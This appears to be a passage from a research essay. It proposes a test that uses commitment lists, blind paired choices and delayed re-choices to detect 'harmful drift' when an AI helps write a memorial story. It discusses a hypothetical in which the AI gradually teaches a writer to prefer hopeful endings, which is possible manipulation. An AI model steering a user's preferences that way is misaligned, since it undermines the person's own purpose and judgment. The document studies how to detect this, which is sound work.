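An evaluation that combines several kinds of evidence can do better than one that only compares texts. The following procedure is a proposal that researchers would need to try on real projects.

1. Before seeing any AI text, the author writes down what the work is for and the few commitments it must keep.
2. During the work, the system records who proposed each change to a commitment, whether the author agreed to it and why.
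3. At the end, the AI prepares a faithful version, which keeps the original commitments, and a departed version, which includes the changes. It discloses the differences without identifying either version, for example "one gives the wife's death a full scene and the other gives it one sentence".
4. The author reads both versions and chooses the one that serves the purpose better.
5. Several weeks later, the author chooses again between newly written versions.

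Writing the list first gives the author a chance to think before seeing the AI's suggestions. The author can change a commitment at any time, but the list makes the change visible.

The blind choice matters because people may favour a version for reasons unrelated to the commitment. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues knew which paragraph was their own, and they may have chosen the other because it was better written. The AI should write both versions afresh, with similar length and polish, so that the author can't recognise her own sentences, though she may still guess which version follows her first idea. The question should name the purpose, such as "Which of these would you read at the memorial?", because she might choose the smuggler story if asked only which was more enjoyable.

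A single choice could also be due to chance, so the system could offer the author five pairs of scenes that differ on the same commitment. If she had no preference and chose at random, she would have only about a 3% chance of picking the version that departs from the commitment in all five pairs.

Asking again later gives any temporary influence time to fade. The social media experiment suggests that a few weeks would remove some of it, though probably not all. An evaluator can then read the two answers together.

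| First choice | Later choice | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Departed | Departed | Creative reinterpretation |
| Faithful | Faithful | Harmful drift |
| Departed | Faithful | Unclear: influence may have faded, or the author may have changed her mind |
| Faithful | Departed | Unclear: the new idea may have grown on her |

Presumably the memorial writer would choose the elegy twice and the other writer would choose the chest twice, so the test could separate them even though their drafts are identical. The test would be too slow to use for every change of plot, but reasonable for a few commitments in work that matters. A writer whose memorial is on Saturday could make the blind choice, but not the later one.

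### Cases the test can't decide

Suppose two writers both list grief as a commitment, accept the chest in round four for the same stated reason, and choose the chest story both times. One has found the story she was looking for, while the AI has gradually taught the other to prefer hopeful endings, and her new taste has lasted. Their records are the same, so the test must give the same result for both. The argument from identical texts therefore applies to the whole record too.

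Both changes count as creative reinterpretation if lasting, informed endorsement is enough. Someone who thinks the second writer has lost something needs a way to tell legitimate influence from manipulation, and more rounds of choosing between drafts wouldn't provide one.

When the two choices differ, the test can't determine which deserves more weight. The writer made the later choice with more distance from the AI's suggestions, but she made the earlier one while she still remembered the reason for each change. Her life may also have changed in between. A writer who loved the chest in March and lost her own husband in April might choose the elegy in May without having been misled in March.

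The test also needs a faithful version. The essay writer described by Kim and colleagues began without knowing what tone the essay should have, so a faithful version had no earlier wish about tone to follow. The writer could compare several drafts and pick a favourite, but that preference wouldn't show whether the work had drifted.

Some losses would go undetected at every step. For example, if the writer forgets to list the keeper's silence, the keeper may speak in both versions, and she would have no version to choose that preserves the silence.

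Finally, more than one person may be responsible for the work. Both times, the writer might choose the chest and the wife's family the elegy. The test would have measured both preferences correctly, but the writer and the family would still have to agree on which story to read at the memorial.
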